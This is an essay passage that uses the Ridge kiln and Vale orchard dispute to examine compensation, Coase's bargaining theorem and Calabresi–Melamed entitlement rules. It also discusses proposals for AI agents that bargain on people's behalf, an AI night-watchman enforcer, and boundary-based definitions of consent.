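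Allowing crossings in return for payment also relies on the principle that whoever infringes a right owes the victim compensation. The usual example is a hiker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and survive a blizzard. She did nothing wrong overall, but most people think she should pay for the window. The philosopher Jesse Spafford disputes the principle in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (2025). Suppose a computer glitch sends you an email from a neighbour's account, giving you permission to do something. You do it, and she suffers a large loss. You have infringed her right, since she never consented. You could have phoned her to check, but it wasn't negligent to rely on the email, so it seems unfair for you to bear the whole loss. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen replies that it would be even less fair to leave the loss with the neighbour. Spafford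 thinks a theory of fair shares might distribute it in some other way.

Ridge knows about its dust, so it can't call the dust a glitch. Spafford's other argument affects Ridge more. If a trespasser causes an owner distress, the trespass doesn't by itself explain why he owes her $1,000 instead of $5. The amount depends on a prior view about what share of good things each of them should have. Most people assume the owner should have whatever she would have had without the trespass. Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, may disagree. Spafford argues that a plausible version of their view is incompatible with a general duty to compensate. A luck egalitarian might say that Vale has rich soil only by luck and Ridge has none, so Ridge need not make up all of the lost harvest.

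Victims may also be entitled to compensation for only part of their loss. *Responsibility and compensation rights* examines whether an intruder owes full compensation or only as much as his responsibility for the harm warrants, which may depend on whether he could have foreseen it. If Ridge's dust unexpectedly killed Vale's bees, Ridge would owe the full loss under the first view but might owe much less under the second.

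### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that pollution is a "reciprocal" problem, because restraining A from harming B harms A. He thought economists should ask how to avoid the more serious harm, instead of how to restrain A. Closing the kiln would do the more serious harm, since it would cost Ridge 60,000 crowns and save Vale 40,000.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he will keep the steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than his other costs, so the liability rule affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

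The same reasoning applies to the kiln. If Vale holds the right, it will accept any sum above 40,000 crowns and Ridge will pay any sum below 60,000, so they make a deal and the kiln runs. If Ridge holds the right, Vale will offer at most 40,000 crowns to close the kiln, so Ridge refuses and the kiln runs. An enforcer who cared only about total production could assign the right by coin toss, but the result would be worth at least 40,000 crowns a year to Vale.

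Coase recognized that bargaining in practice has costs, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. When these costs exceed the gains from a deal, the right stays with whoever the law gave it to, so the law affects what people produce as well as who gets paid. Coase also said that people cannot trade rights until it is established who holds them.

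*Property and Half-Torts* (Fennell 2007) argues that the two harms are less alike than Coase's description suggests. A factory with a "right to pollute" may produce fumes, but it has no right that the fumes reach anybody. The wind may change, or the neighbours may protect themselves. But when the state prohibits an activity, it imposes the resulting loss by force. Vale can still put up a canvas screen if Ridge may fire its kiln, but Ridge has no similar way to protect its income if Vale may forbid the kiln. This distinction clarifies the choice but does not settle it, because Ridge will object that the enforcer would use force only against Ridge, and Vale will object to having to buy a screen.

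### A sacrilegious kiln

Now suppose that bargaining still costs nothing, but Vale's religion teaches that kilns are sacrilegious. Vale would want 200,000 crowns a year to accept a kiln, but it could raise only 50,000 a year to stop one.

| Rule | Vale minds only the lost fruit | Vale thinks kilns sacrilegious |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vale may forbid; Ridge may buy permission | Kiln runs; Vale gets 40,000 to 60,000 | Kiln closes |
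| 2. Ridge may fire if it pays damages | Kiln runs; Vale gets 40,000 | Kiln closes, but if damages are only 40,000, Vale has to pay Ridge to close it |
| 3. Ridge may fire; Vale may buy closure | Kiln runs; Vale gets nothing | Kiln runs; Vale gets nothing |
| 4. Vale may close it if it compensates Ridge | Kiln runs; Vale gets nothing | Kiln runs; Vale gets nothing |

Under the two property rules, the kiln now closes if Vale holds the right and runs if Ridge does. Coase's result no longer holds because a community can turn down any sum but cannot pay more than it has. Both outcomes are efficient, because whichever community holds the right, the other cannot offer enough to change its mind. Calabresi and Melamed make the general point that which outcome is efficient depends on who starts out with what. The drafters therefore cannot use efficiency to decide who should start out with the right.

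The second rule has its own difficulty, since the enforcer must decide whether sacrilege counts as damage. Calabresi and Melamed call such costs "moralisms", such as one man's distress at seeing another sell himself into slavery. They think there is no acceptable objective way to measure these costs, so the state has to ignore them or forbid whatever causes them. An enforcer who regarded Vale's objection as a meddlesome preference would set the damages at 40,000 crowns. The kiln would then earn Ridge only 20,000 a year after damages, so Vale could afford to pay Ridge to close it. An enforcer who took the objection seriously would set the damages at 200,000, and Ridge would close the kiln without being paid. But he would have only Vale's word for that figure, and Vale would have good reason to exaggerate.

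Calabresi and Melamed also consider two neighbours about whom we know only that one likes noise and the other likes silence. If the two can bargain freely, neither efficiency nor a wish for greater equality gives a reason to favour either. One remaining basis for choosing is whether lovers of silence are worthier than lovers of noise. Calabresi and Melamed thought this sounded like justice but found it hard to defend. The other basis is consistency with society's other rights, which would help Ridge and Vale only if their existing rights agreed.

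### AI agents that bargain for everyone

Bargaining may soon become much easier. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that negotiates with millions of others based on its owner's preferences. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. If your child has asthma, your agent would charge a high price for letting diesel lorries into your street. A delivery company's agent would pay you and your neighbours or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital quickly, everyone's agents would lower their prices to let her through.

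Others have taken up the idea. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents introduce attendees to one another, propose dinners and help negotiate community decisions.

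This could work very well for ordinary dust. A thousand growers and a hundred kiln owners could settle their claims every morning according to the wind. It would not help with the sacrilegious kiln, because the table already assumes free bargaining in that case. Even a perfect agent for Vale would still ask for 200,000 crowns and have only 50,000 to offer.

Krier accepts that somebody must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. "The machinery runs either way," he writes, but the choice affects who ends up richer. He adds that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash quickly. Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. This is sensible advice within one country, but Ridge and Vale have no shared courts or parliament, and their own legal traditions may give opposite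 answers.

Krier's remedies for holdouts also affect who has which rights. When many owners must agree, he proposes that they join a bargaining club. Each member privately states the lowest price she would accept, and the club makes a single offer. Krier expects members to be honest because an exaggerated figure might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

Suppose twenty families own Vale's orchards. Nineteen would each accept 2,000 crowns a year, and one devout family wants 10,000. The total is 48,000 crowns, which Ridge could afford. But if the club pays each family the amount it asks for, families gain by exaggerating. If it pays them all the same, each must receive 10,000 crowns to satisfy the devout family, and the total of 200,000 is far more than the kiln earns. The club could outvote the devout family, but the other families would then be selling that family's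 rights without its consent.

Krier would also charge people who keep naming very high prices a percentage of the price they name. At an invented rate of 5 per cent, Vale would pay 10,000 crowns a year for naming a price of 200,000. The charge would discourage bluffing, but someone whose price was sincere would pay as much as a bluffer. Krier adds that any group that vetoes a project should reimburse those who lose by the veto. That requirement resembles the fourth rule for the kiln, and it would take back part of the right Vale was supposed to have.

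Someone also has to decide which matters payment can settle. Krier wants markets to settle matters such as delivery routes, and equally weighted votes to settle matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. Ridge will say that the kiln is a business, while Vale will say that it affects the character of the valley. A vote would also require deciding who votes, since Ridge would win a joint ballot if it had twice as many people. Krier excludes other matters from bargaining altogether, saying that the state must enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, such as man-made pandemics, that no payment could make acceptable. The devout in Vale may also consider a kiln unacceptable at any price.

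One reader of the essay warned in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's site that people with better agents, probably the rich, could cheat everyone else. Krier suggests that governments provide basic agents for those who can't afford one, much as they provide public defenders. Another reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because they show how much people care. If Vale's growers have to walk to Ridge to complain, Ridge can see that the problem matters to them, but it would learn much less from ten thousand automatic messages.

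### A judge both sides accept

When payment and bargaining fail, the parties can appoint a judge, as the United States and Canada did over the Trail smelter. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests three ways for an AI enforcer to resolve unclear cases. A real panel of people, AIs or people with AI assistance could rule on them. The enforcer could instead simulate a chosen panel and follow the agreement its members would reach. Or it could work out a fair bargain between the major powers, weighted by each one's power.

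A real panel is the easiest to trust, because the losing side can hear the arguments and read the reasons. Neyman leaves open who would appoint its members and expects the powers to find a compromise. If Ridge and Vale each named one member and those two chose a third, the third would probably decide every hard case, and both communities might accept this as a fair gamble. A simulated panel would be quicker and could include people who would never agree to serve. But the losing side would have to believe that the simulation was accurate, and whoever selected the simulated members could largely determine the result.

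A bargain weighted by power may be the only kind that powerful states would sign. It is hard to see why Vale should regard it as fair. Suppose Vale minds only the lost fruit, the kiln stays closed unless the two sides agree, and the enforcer divides the gain from an agreement in proportion to power. The kiln earns 20,000 crowns more than it destroys. If Ridge is three times as powerful as Vale, its share of this gain is 15,000 crowns, so it pays Vale

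60,000 − 15,000 = 45,000 crowns.

If Ridge and Vale are equally powerful, Ridge pays Vale 50,000. But if the kiln is allowed to run when talks fail, there is no gain to divide, and Vale gets nothing however powerful it is. In this example, the payment depends far more on what happens without an agreement than on how the enforcer weighs power.

The first commenter on Neyman's proposal made this point about states, which compare any offer with their best alternative if the talks fail. Today war is available as a last resort, so if war is banned, the choice of replacement is very important. The commenter thought that present property rights without war could be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but that it would be hard to specify one for unclaimed resources such as those in space. A major power might also reject any fallback that left it worse off than it expected to be without the night watchman.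 The drafters might then have to settle at the start the questions they wanted to leave to a judge.

Another commenter doubted that disputes go unsettled for lack of an impartial judge. People with little stake in a dispute have always existed, but powerful parties have rarely deferred to them. A better judge would help Ridge and Vale only if both would rather lose occasionally than have no settlement. Vale might accept occasional losses in disputes over fruit but refuse to let any outsider rule on sacrilege.

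### Consent

All these arrangements depend on knowing when someone has agreed to something. An enforcer that couldn't recognize consent would stop the surgeon in davidad's example (*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*) from operating. Critch's test in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* is whether a crossing respects the other party's own decision rule. That test would let the surgeon go ahead, because the patient's decision rule leads her to accept the operation.

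This idea is attractive because the enforcer doesn't have to ask whether the operation is good for her. But Critch's decision rule describes how a system behaves, and he stresses that his measure of error tests how well the rule predicts behaviour, not how well the system chooses. Suppose a famine leaves Vale so desperate that it would sign anything for a cartload of grain. An accurate description of Vale's decision-making would predict that it would sign, and Ridge could say it had respected Vale's decision rule. Most people would still want to know how Vale came to be starving, especially if Ridge had bought up the grain.

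Critch praises the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model of respect for autonomy. The report requires researchers to inform people, make sure they understand, and obtain their agreement without coercion or undue influence. These conditions would rule out the famine contract if the enforcer judged Ridge's offer to be undue influence. To make that judgment, the enforcer would need a standard for how hard one community may press another.

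The people of Vale may also disagree about the kiln. Their council might sell permission over the devout family's objection, or refuse even though nineteen families want the money. Under Critch's definition, either each family or the whole of Vale can count as a system with its own decision rule, so the enforcer would have to choose who can give consent.

Some crossings may remain forbidden even if everyone consents. The commenter who asked davidad about carbon dioxide also asked whether euthanasia would always violate a bodily boundary. Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement inalienable when the law forbids its holder to sell it, as with a person's freedom or, in some societies, a kidney. Their reasons for such rules include other people's distress and the belief that the seller is making a mistake. A person in Vale who asked a doctor in Ridge to help her die would clearly have consented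 to the crossing. If Vale's law forbade it and Ridge's allowed it, the enforcer would have to decide whether the boundary belonged to the patient or to Vale.
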